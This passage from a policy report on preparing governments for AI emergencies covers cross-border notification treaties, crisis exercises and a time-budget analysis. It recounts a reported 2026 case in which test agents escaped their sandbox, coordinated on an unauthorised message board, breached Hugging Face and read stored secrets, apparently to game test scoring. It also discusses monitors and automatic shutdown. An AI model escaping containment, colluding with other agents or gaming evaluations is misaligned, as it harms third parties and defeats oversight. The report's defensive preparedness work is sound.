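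The 2026 incidents have several features of a creeping crisis. Each was minor on its own, they happened at different companies and in different countries, and each victim mainly dealt with its own part, as Services Australia did when it closed its portal. People also have reasons to tolerate the cause, since the same models write software and answer customers' questions.

Boin and colleagues' description of creeping crises as short of attention fits AI less well. AI had plenty of attention in 2026, including from presidents and the heads of AI companies. In Mastroianni and colleagues' terms, the threat is in plain sight and people disagree about how serious it is. More publicity would do little to resolve that disagreement. An agreed count of incidents, collected the same way every quarter, might do more, because it would at least show whether incidents were becoming more frequent or were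 only being reported more often.

A government may also face a slow crisis and a fast one at once, because a problem can build over years while each intrusion can be over in hours. A duty officer with a telephone and a list of triggers is well suited to handling a single intrusion, but will not notice that it is the ninth since spring with the same cause. Someone else needs to be responsible for the slow problem and report on it to a minister on fixed dates. These dates force a decision, as the obvious start of a flood would, because the minister has to either act or explain why not.

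The duty officer should pass each closed file to whoever tracks the build-up. Otherwise, a government that gets better at handling intrusions could get worse at seeing the pattern they form, because it would treat each case as a success.

Developers can help authorities estimate when a slowly building crisis might arrive. Zhang and colleagues point out that the EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to estimate when they might build one that passes their highest existing risk tier, so that authorities can plan beforehand. Such an estimate may be wrong, and a company has commercial reasons to keep it vague, but it gives officials a date by which to have legal powers and contacts ready.

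AI emergencies are also likely to cross borders. In the earlier invented example, an agent had copied itself to servers in Ireland. If the developer were American and the hospitals at risk British, at least three governments would have some claim to act, but only Ireland's could order the data centre to do anything. Boin describes two broad strategies for such connected systems. One is to cut connections so that a failure cannot spread, which protects people but loses the benefits of being connected. The other is to keep the connections and get better at detecting trouble and responding together, which requires some prior agreement between governments.

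### The duty to tell other countries

The oldest relevant agreement is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986 after the Soviet Union did not promptly warn other countries about Chernobyl. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The country where it happened must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and tell them what happened, when and exactly where. It must then keep them informed, for example about the likely course of the accident and the weather that will carry the material.

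Each country must also name a contact point staffed at all times. This is the cheapest part of the convention and probably the easiest to copy. With a list of these contact points, OpenAI could have sent its message about the Medicare breach to one of them instead of to an inbox for public tip-offs.

The convention has two weaknesses that an AI version would inherit. It does not specify how much radiation makes an accident significant for another country, and it does not penalise a government that fails to report one. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium. Scientists traced the likely source to the southern Urals in Russia, where there is a large nuclear fuel plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no country reported an accident. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so a government could argue that the duty to notify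 did not apply.

A similar threshold for AI would probably not have required anyone to report the Medicare breach, so the duty would have to cover dangerous faults as well as damage. European scientists could also prove without Russia's help that a release had happened, which a foreign government often cannot do for an AI incident. A government can notify others only of what it knows, so an international duty would need national laws that make companies report to their governments first.

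### Agreements prepared in advance

Chatham House argued in March 2026 that governments should draft AI agreements now and adopt them when a crisis creates the political will. It found that crises rarely produce new ways of governing and more often bring existing ones into use. Its model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led the drafting of an amendment years earlier, so negotiators had a draft to work from when enough countries were willing to adopt one.

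A ready-made agreement of this kind needs a settled core, including its scope, the main obligations and how countries will check compliance. The rest should come in separate parts, so that governments can choose the ones that match the crisis. Existing bodies should enforce the agreement where possible. Governments could agree on the text without committing to sign it, and leave the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each gives up, until later. Organisations can also prepare without waiting for a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks that involve AI.

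Hydrofluorocarbons are a favourable case. Scientists knew which chemicals to restrict and could measure them, and the amendment changed a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, that already had a procedure for amendments and a fund to help poorer countries. A draft for AI might describe outdated systems by the time anyone needed it. Dividing a draft into separate parts reduces this problem but does not remove it. Chatham House also accepts that whether governments use a draft will depend on political will at the time.

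The most useful text to prepare is therefore probably a narrow one that does not depend on what the AI system can do. For example, governments could agree that when one reports an agent running on servers in another's territory, the government there will, within two hours, ask the servers' owner to disconnect them and preserve their contents. The three governments in the Irish example would still argue about the facts, but they would not have to negotiate a procedure while the agent copied itself.

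Chatham House considers open talks among many countries too slow for an emergency, although they help to establish a common vocabulary. It recommends direct lines between officials and between technical experts instead. During the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, experts in different countries could work together outside normal diplomacy. Chatham House also proposes that the international network of AI safety institutes host rapid-response teams, starting with allies who already share intelligence. Starting with these allies is practical, but it leaves out China, which has many of the leading AI developers outside the United States.

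### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

China and the United States have more common ground on AI risk thresholds than their different terms suggest. According to Zhang and colleagues, a framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" that give early warning of a dangerous capability and "red lines" that a model should not cross. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, which are also the main concerns of American developers. If officials agreed in advance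 how the two countries' thresholds compare, they would spend less time on definitions during an emergency call.

Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing have failed for the simpler reason that nobody answered. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Both incidents involved an accusation, and officials may not want to speak before their leaders have settled what to say. In an AI emergency, the caller may be admitting a mistake, which is harder still because the message could reveal what the caller's most advanced systems can do.

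A narrow message reduces that problem. A government whose agent has escaped could say which addresses the agent is using and how to recognise it, without explaining how it works, much as security agencies share the signs of a computer virus. Using the line when nothing is wrong might also help. Washington and Moscow set up an emergency link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and its operators exchange test messages every hour, so each side soon finds out if the other has stopped answering.

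## Exercising the plan

A government can set out its triggers, contact lists and legal powers on paper without knowing whether they work together. In an exercise, staff respond to an invented emergency and can discover a wrong telephone number or a missing legal power before a real emergency happens.

### What an organisation has to learn

In the Indonesian earthquake survey, people who had taken part in drills or similar activities were no more likely to evacuate immediately. This finding is a poor guide to exercises for agencies. People in a household drill usually practise something they already know they should do, such as walking to higher ground after an earthquake, and the people who decide to leave are the ones who walk. Agency staff have to learn who can sign an order, what other agencies see as their own job, and whom to ring at night.

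An agency also has to retain what departing staff have learned. If an official learns in a March exercise how to reach a cloud company's engineers and moves to another ministry in June, the agency loses that knowledge unless someone has written it into the procedure.

Emergency managers use several kinds of exercise. In a tabletop exercise, participants sit together and describe what they would do as a facilitator reveals the scenario. In a command post exercise, they work from their usual offices and telephone and email one another in real time. A full-scale exercise adds field staff, vehicles and equipment. Tabletops are cheap and suit a new plan, but someone who only describes making a call will not discover that nobody answers. Cheap exercises can still be realistic. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) reviewed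 simulations that put health staff under time pressure without a live drill, and found many of the same learning benefits.

### How rarely anyone has tested exercises against real events

*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies, 76% of them American. Immediately after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent and confident. Organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at whether people later did their jobs differently or responded better to a real emergency.

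Beerens and Tehler (2016), in *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation*, found that researchers often use exercises but seldom study how organisations evaluate them. Little had changed by 2025, when Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, called the effect of exercises on real emergencies an underdeveloped research area. They found 15 studies with lessons on exercise design, only six of which gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria.

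Large emergencies are too rare for researchers to test statistically what leads to a good response, according to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*. Organisations could at least check whether they improve from one exercise to the next, but their records are often too poor. *Disaster Exercises to Prepare Hospitals for Mass-Casualty Incidents* (Verheul, Dückers and colleagues, 2018) compared earlier and later evaluation reports from Dutch hospitals. The number of problems rose in six categories, fell in six and stayed the same in two, and the researchers could not establish that crisis teams were learning. The increases may also mean that evaluators had become more observant. Only 30% of the suggested improvements related to an objective that the hospital had set for the exercise.

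#### The Manchester Arena bombing

Events in Manchester in 2017 allowed a rare comparison between an exercise and a real emergency. In March, health staff held two exercises to test a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. One was a tabletop exercise for 108 people. The other ran in real time and simulated a suicide bombing and shooting at the city's airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and the health service used the new plan that night.

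Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health staff who had responded to attacks in 2017, almost all of the staff in Manchester. Those who had been in a recent exercise rated their training higher than the others rated theirs (averages of 3.61 and 3.06). This was the only significant difference among 18 comparisons. The two groups rated their own performance similarly, and about nine in ten in each said their role had been clear.

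The researchers call their findings strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response, which overstates what a small survey of self-ratings can show. But the comparison could also miss a real benefit, because staff who had not taken part worked that night beside colleagues who had, and everyone used a plan that the exercises had tested. One responder said in an interview that the service would not have dared to use the new plan without the second exercise. Hospitals already knew how many patients to expect, so ambulance controllers did not have to phone each one to ask.

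The type of exercise seemed to matter. Of those who took part in the real-time exercise, 86% said it had made a difference to how they responded, compared with 38% for the tabletop exercise. But some people had attended both, and the survey included only 13 people from the tabletop exercise. One responder, who had panicked for a few minutes before finding a card listing what to do, doubted that the training would have worked as well six months later.

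The hospitals had corrected several faults in the weeks between their exercises and the attack, but the police had not fixed a problem found a year earlier. A public inquiry into the bombing found that an exercise had shown how easily the duty officer, who was responsible for alerting the other emergency services, could become overloaded. On the night of the attack, the fire service took more than two hours to reach the arena.

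### Exercise Cygnus, 2016

The UK's Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic that infected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. More than 950 people, from ministers to prison staff, took part over three days in October 2016. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) concluded that the country's command arrangements were sound, but its plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

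The report listed 22 lessons. Some organisations had no written plans and relied on staff's memories, including fading ones of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Local bodies doubted that social care could cope if hospitals moved patients out to free beds. Some specialists were advising several areas at once, which would be impossible if every part of the country needed them.

In a ministerial statement of October 2020, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020), the government said it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. But an internal review in June 2020, which later became evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, counted only eight as fully complete. Both can be true, because a department can act on a recommendation, for example by setting up a working group, without completing it.

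Cygnus's clearest success was its recommendation to prepare changes to the law, which led to the draft bill behind the Coronavirus Act. Work on social care went much less well. Reed writes in *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic* that from 2018 the health department slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 strands of pandemic work, including better preparation for care homes, because civil servants were planning for the UK to leave the European Union without a deal. The board that oversaw readiness for pandemic influenza did not meet for a year. In spring 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes within a month.

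This resembles what DellaVigna and colleagues found in US cities, where staff ranked the priorities of senior decision-makers above evidence in helping them adopt a change. The care home work had a lower priority than a deadline that was months away, although nobody had shown that the work was unnecessary.

Secrecy also made delay easier, because for about three and a half years few people outside government could ask what had happened to the 22 lessons. In March 2020, PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* cited a newspaper report that the government had considered the findings too sensitive to publish. The Guardian published a leaked copy of the report in May 2020, and the government published it that October.

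Cygnus also had a limited scope. The scenario started in week seven, after the virus had arrived, and the organisers had already scheduled the main ministerial meetings. Participants never had to decide whether a distant outbreak required them to act, a decision many governments delayed in early 2020. Eight months before Cygnus, the UK had run a much smaller tabletop exercise on MERS, a coronavirus. It raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but the national plan stayed focused on influenza.

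### Crimson Contagion, 2019

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, tourists returned from China with a new influenza virus, which infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000.

The October 2019 draft report described disputes over who was in charge. The health department was supposed to lead, but it lacked clear legal authority and enough money. States did not know how to ask for equipment, and the country could not make enough masks and other supplies for itself.

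The first confirmed US case of COVID-19 came about three months later. That was too little time to pass a law or build a mask factory, so Crimson Contagion is a weaker example of neglect than Cygnus. But the mask shortage was already known. The federal government had handed out much of its stock during the 2009 pandemic and largely failed to replace it. Three months was also enough time to settle who would lead the response, since that needed a presidential decision more than new money. President Trump moved the lead from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency in March 2020, when the response was already under way.

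The two exercises suggest sorting corrections by how long they take. A ministry can update an AI contact list in a day, while a law allowing it to disconnect a data centre may take a year or more. For slow corrections, officials also need a temporary measure, such as a written promise from the largest cloud companies to act on a request while parliament debates the law.

### Exercises for AI emergencies

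In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held what it described as the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours discussing how they would share information and coordinate their response to a cyberattack involving an AI system. A discussion cannot show how long it would take to reach an official on a Sunday. Responding to an attack on an AI system also raises different questions from responding to an AI agent that attacks others.

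In RAND's "Day After" games, a format it developed in the 1990s for nuclear crises, players respond to a future emergency and then return to the present to discuss what they wish the government had prepared. RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers a series of these games about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), with a scenario called the Robot Insurgency. Such games are good at revealing powers that players want to use but find the government lacks. They are less useful for testing a particular agency, unless the players are the people who would be on duty.

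Further government exercises are at an early stage. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to set up a community of people who manage AI incidents, and tabletop exercises are one of the ways it might look for gaps.

AI companies are rehearsing too, partly for how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophe. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately been working through that reaction. They expect the catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her they expected a major event within six to 12 months. The planning is mostly about educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow.

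OpenAI told Curi that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and do not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may well rehearse containment separately, but a government should not assume that a company has practised handing over its logs at 3am just because it has planned for congressional hearings. The government could find out by inviting the company to a joint exercise.

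### Designing an exercise

The table shows part of an invented exercise that would take one morning. Each message is an inject, a scripted event that organisers give to the players.

| Time | Inject | What observers record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.30am | A developer emails the government's published reporting address. One of its agents may be using stolen passwords at a payments company. | When somebody reads the email, and whom they ring |
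| 7.15am | The payments company says its failures began before the agent logged in, and blames a software update. | Whether agencies wait for more evidence, and who sets a deadline |
| 8am | The developer asks the government to have a cloud provider cut off 30 accounts. Two belong to a hospital. | When the request reaches someone with the power to grant it |
| 8.20am | The minister is on a flight until noon. | Whether the deputy knows that he or she can sign |
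| 9am | The cloud provider's lawyer asks which law the order relies on. | How long it takes to send a written answer |

The official who can authorise the shutdown has to take part. This is possible, since the health secretary chaired one of the meetings in Cygnus. Engineers or managers who can act for the cloud provider should take part too. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise that would look successful except that the analysts who detect an intruder do not know who can approve disabling the account. Its author works for a company that sells security testing, but the failure she describes is much like the one in Manchester's police control room.

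The exercise should use real telephones and inboxes, and observers should record when each step starts and ends, to show whether the whole chain is fast enough for the hazard. Observers should also record side effects. If a hospital spends an hour working from paper records at a quiet time of day, officials will have a better idea of the harm a real disconnection would cause. They may then be readier to order one, or may find that they need a narrower order.

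The evidence in an exercise should be ambiguous, as it would be in reality. Curi describes a recent attack on South Korean banks in which the hacker allegedly stole data using tools based on Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, and then asked an Anthropic product for help finding places to sell it. An official who saw only one company's records would misjudge who was involved. In some exercises, the right decision should be to wait or take only a small step, because players who know that every scenario ends in catastrophe will learn to order a shutdown every time.

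Organisers should hold the first discussion before revealing what was really happening. In the flood survey, county emergency managers judged the same decision more favourably when little damage followed, and players who know the ending are likely to judge decisions by their outcomes too.

Every problem then needs a named owner and a deadline for fixing it. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has proposed that each government in the UK publish its findings within three months of a pandemic exercise and an action plan within six, and that one online archive hold all the reports and plans. On that timetable, the Cygnus findings would have been due in January 2017.

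Publishing full details of the problems found in an AI emergency exercise would be unwise, because a list of undefended systems would help attackers. A government could instead publish the number of problems, who is responsible for fixing each one and whether the fix is overdue, and give the details to a parliamentary committee in private.

English hospitals offer a model for how often to exercise a plan. The health service requires them to test their communications every six months, hold a tabletop exercise every year, and run a live exercise every three years. An AI institute could start the communications tests now by sending a message to each agency's reporting address at an inconvenient hour. Such a test would probably have revealed that Services Australia staff checked one inbox only once a day.

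### False confidence

Participants often leave an exercise feeling ready. After national pandemic tabletop exercises, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. They may have been right, but no emergency had tested their judgment. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* found that participants in Asia, the Middle East and Africa rated their exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. When a minister is told that an exercise went well, this may therefore mean only that participants enjoyed working together.

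Preparing for an exercise can also make the results look better. Most of the local bodies in Cygnus had revised and exercised their plans in the run-up, so the exercise tested them at their best. A government that gives agencies a month's notice of an AI exercise should expect them to have updated their contact details by the time it starts. That preparation is a good reason to hold the exercise, but it makes the results a poor measure of how the agencies would cope without notice.

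A scenario can also make a plan look better than it is by leaving out what the plan cannot handle. If every AI exercise starts with a developer reporting its own escaped agent, nobody will practise for a case where a bank notices an intruder and no developer admits owning it. Someone outside the planning team should therefore write some of the scenarios and try to make the plan fail.

Marking a correction as complete does not show that it works. A FedScoop article recommends repeating the relevant part of the exercise after each correction. For an AI emergency, the organisers should choose people who missed the first exercise, give them only the revised procedure, and time how long they take to reach an official who can sign the order.

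## Timing one emergency from first signal to action

An exercise shows how long each office takes to do its part. Evacuation planners check whether the whole chain is fast enough for a given hazard by adding up the time each step takes.

### The time budget

People can escape a hazard only if the time between its first detectable sign and the harm is longer than everything that has to happen in between:

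time available > detection + confirmation + decision + notification + preparation + action

Detection lasts from when a sign first exists until somebody notices it. Confirmation is the checking that follows, and the decision stage ends when someone with authority chooses what to do. Notification is delivering the warning to those who must act. Preparation might mean packing a car or finding a hospital's paper forms, and action is driving to safety or disconnecting a system. Sorensen and Mileti later used similar stages in guidance on dam and levee failures for the US Army Corps of Engineers.

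The failure of Teton Dam in Idaho on 5 June 1976 shows how the time available in an emergency gets used. Workers noticed muddy water leaking beside the dam at about 7.30am. Crews tried to plug the leak, and at about 10.45am the engineers warned the sheriffs downstream. The dam broke at 11.57am, and the water reached the town of Rexburg at about 2.30pm, about seven hours after workers noticed the leak. Confirming the danger and deciding to warn took more than three of those hours, which left under four to warn residents and get them out. Most people escaped, but the flood killed 11. A town just below the dam would have had little more than an hour after the sheriffs were warned.

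People on Japan's coast in 2011 had much less time. The first large waves reached some places about half an hour after the earthquake, and the evacuees in the survey took 22 minutes on average to set off.

Planners who add up average times will be too optimistic, because one slow step can use up the whole margin. If each of the six steps has a one in ten chance of taking far longer than planned, and the delays are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one will. A time budget should therefore be based on how long each step takes in bad conditions, such as on a Sunday night when the usual official is on a plane.

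### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to work together, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Two of the three investigators work for METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

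Most times below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the victim's reconstruction.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. On-call staff trace the activity to a test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and take it offline |
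| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00.06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04.38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems for the first time |
| 11 July, 16.07 | Agents run their own commands there |
| 13 July, 14.14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
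| 19 July, 12.03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17.37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The times given for the response come from the two companies' own accounts. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack or responded to it, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The companies' records also differ in places. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, at 04.01 on 9 July the agents took over an outside computer, which they used as a staging post, but OpenAI's reconstruction shows them first running commands on it at 08.30. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends recording agents' actions and network events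 on one clock. Without a shared clock, investigators cannot time the shorter steps reliably.

### How the response fits the budget

The time available depends on which event counts as the first sign. OpenAI had about two weeks between the June alert and the first theft of data from Hugging Face, or 76 and a half hours if the count starts when the agents reached the internet on 8 July. The intervals below use the later starting point, which leaves less time to respond.

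| Step | Interval | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection by OpenAI | Agents reach the internet, to the alert on 19 July | 11 and a half days |
| Confirmation and decision by OpenAI | Alert, to staff beginning to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes (split unknown) |
| Notification of Hugging Face | Alert, to OpenAI's message on 20 July | Between 12 and 36 hours |
| Preparation by OpenAI | No separate interval reported | Unknown |
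| Action by OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the tests, to a full block on new ones | Under 31 hours (exact time unknown) |
| Hugging Face's whole response | First theft of data, to cutting off access | At most 58 hours (split unknown) |
| Hugging Face tells law enforcement | First theft of data, to a report made by 16 July | At most 6 days (exact time unknown) |
| OpenAI tells a government | No date reported | Unknown |

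OpenAI began stopping its tests more than 11 days after the agents reached the internet, so it exceeded its 76-hour budget by over eight days. Even that overstates its performance, because the alert on 19 July concerned a later break-in on OpenAI's own systems. The agents' last recorded action against Hugging Face was six days earlier.

Detection took by far the most time on this count, but OpenAI had spotted related trouble earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a month before the June alert, an internal team had seen one agent using a message board and others getting online without permission. On 27 June, the responders identified the test responsible. In PADM terms, they had received and checked the warning but did not conclude that they had to act.

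On 5 July, staff acted within the day, closing the route the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand why the message board mattered, and agents reached the internet again by another route about 47 hours after the replacement server went online. A budget that recorded only how quickly staff closed the incident would have shown this response as a success.

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts, but nobody connected them or raised their priority while the attack was under way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers spread through its systems over a weekend. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day.

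The companies might also have linked their investigations sooner. When they compared evidence on 20 July, they found the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's records. They had already been in touch on 17 July, but only about OpenAI's data as a customer. If Hugging Face had found the server's name by 17 July, which neither account establishes, comparing evidence that day could have revealed the connection before agents broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

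No government appears to have helped stop the attack. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement by 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI's report does not mention notifying any government. OpenAI's role became public on 21 July. In late August, about six weeks after the attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

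### A hospital network instead

The attack did not disrupt the models and data that Hugging Face's customers use, so a slow response did less harm than it might have. In a hypothetical variant, an agent escapes from a developer's test and enters the computers that a cloud company runs for 12 hospitals. The developer cannot remove it, so a government agency has to get the cloud company to disconnect the affected servers and get the hospitals to switch to paper records.

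The example allows 24 hours to respond, based on the timing at Hugging Face. The agents there took about 11 and a half hours to get from their first data to running commands, and then under 13 hours to gain control across several groups of machines. The example assumes that the first detectable sign is the agent's entry, and that the hospitals lose their records when the agent reaches a similar level of control.

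The developer's six hours of checking roughly match OpenAI's on 19 July. The report then waits 12 hours in an inbox, much less than the day and a half that OpenAI's email waited in Australia. The other times are guesses. Each remedy changes only the steps it would directly affect:

- *Faster reporting*: the developer checks for one hour, then rings a number that somebody always answers.
- *A trigger*: a written rule says that an escaped agent in a hospital system requires disconnection, so officials only check that the report meets it.
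- *Prior authority*: a named official already has the legal power and a draft order.
- *A rehearsed chain*: the cloud company and hospitals have practised their parts and take half as long.

| Step (hours) | No remedy | Faster reporting | Trigger | Prior authority | Rehearsed chain | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Developer's confirmation | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
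| Notification of the agency | 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Decision: is this serious enough? | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Decision: who can sign, under which law? | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Notification of cloud company and hospitals | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Preparation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Action | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **42** | **26** | **38.5** | **37** | **38** | **13.5** |
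| **Time saved** | | **16** | **3.5** | **5** | **4** | **28.5** |

Without any remedy, the chain takes 42 hours and misses the 24-hour deadline by 18. Faster reporting alone cuts it to 26 hours, and adding any one of the other three remedies brings it under 24. Those three together, without faster reporting, cut it only to 29.5 hours.

This ranking depends on the guesses. Authority granted in advance would save more time than faster reporting if finding the legal power took over 17 hours, which is plausible where no law clearly applies and officials have to ask a court. Where a government already has a staffed reporting line, the decision steps would be the longest ones left to shorten. A rehearsal might also help more than the table shows, because officials could learn from it that nobody reads the inbox.

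Faster reporting also has a drawback, because a developer that calls after one hour will sometimes be wrong. The early call should therefore start only steps that take little effort, such as telling the hospitals to print their medication lists. Hospitals could then prepare while the developer kept checking. This would shorten the chain further, because the table assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends.

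None of the four remedies helps if detection fails. If the developer took as long to notice as OpenAI did in July, the hospitals would lose their records 10 days before anyone made a call. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The company was judging its own system and knew what to look for, but its estimate suggests the right test, which is how much of the available time is left when somebody first looks at the alert.

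### When people cannot be quick enough

OpenAI's new procedure aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. Staff are then expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 19 July, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords and other secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, while staff were still investigating. A pause within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read the secrets, provided that it took effect immediately.

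Bringing in a government takes longer. Suppose the developer uses its full hour and then reports within 15 minutes, as US nuclear plants must after declaring an emergency. An official signs an order in 15 minutes, and the agency takes 15 to reach the cloud company and hospitals. The hospitals take 30 minutes to prepare, and the company then takes 15 to disconnect. The total is two and a half hours, assuming everyone is awake and no one disagrees. If harm can follow the first sign sooner than that, human decisions that go through a government will be too slow. If harm can arrive within an hour, a developer's own decisions will be too slow as well.

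Protection against harm that fast has to be in place before the emergency. An automatic shutdown stops a system when a monitor detects a set condition. OpenAI is working on a cautious version that would end a test if the staff it paged did not respond within a short period. Limits set beforehand restrict what an agent can do, such as which computers it can reach or how long it can run. Weak evidence from the Hugging Face attack suggests that time limits help. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell sharply after many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of the main coordinators they had identified. The agents had also found little that would help them cheat, so the end of the runs only partly explains the drop.

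The objection to automatic shutdown is that it will stop systems that should have kept running. The first stage of Anthropic's search for past incidents flagged millions of transcripts to find four cases. A shutdown rule that sensitive would have stopped millions of harmless runs. In a hospital, a false shutdown could delay treatment. Anyone who learned what triggers a shutdown could also cause one on purpose.

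A false stop delayed part of Hugging Face's own response. Its analysts tried to use commercial AI models to go through records of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers and still finished in hours what it said would usually take days. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. An automatic limit can therefore delay responders in the kind of emergency it exists for, unless they have a tested way around it.

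The harm from a false stop depends on which system is stopped. Halting a test run wastes some computing time, so a developer can set a low threshold for stopping and let staff restart the run after checking. The cost-loss rule gives a much higher threshold for switching off an AI system that doctors are using. In that case, an automatic rule could cut the system's connections to outside computers and keep the hospital's own records running, while a person decides about the rest. Hospitals would have to test this in advance, because a system that depends on an outside cloud company may stop working when the connection is cut.
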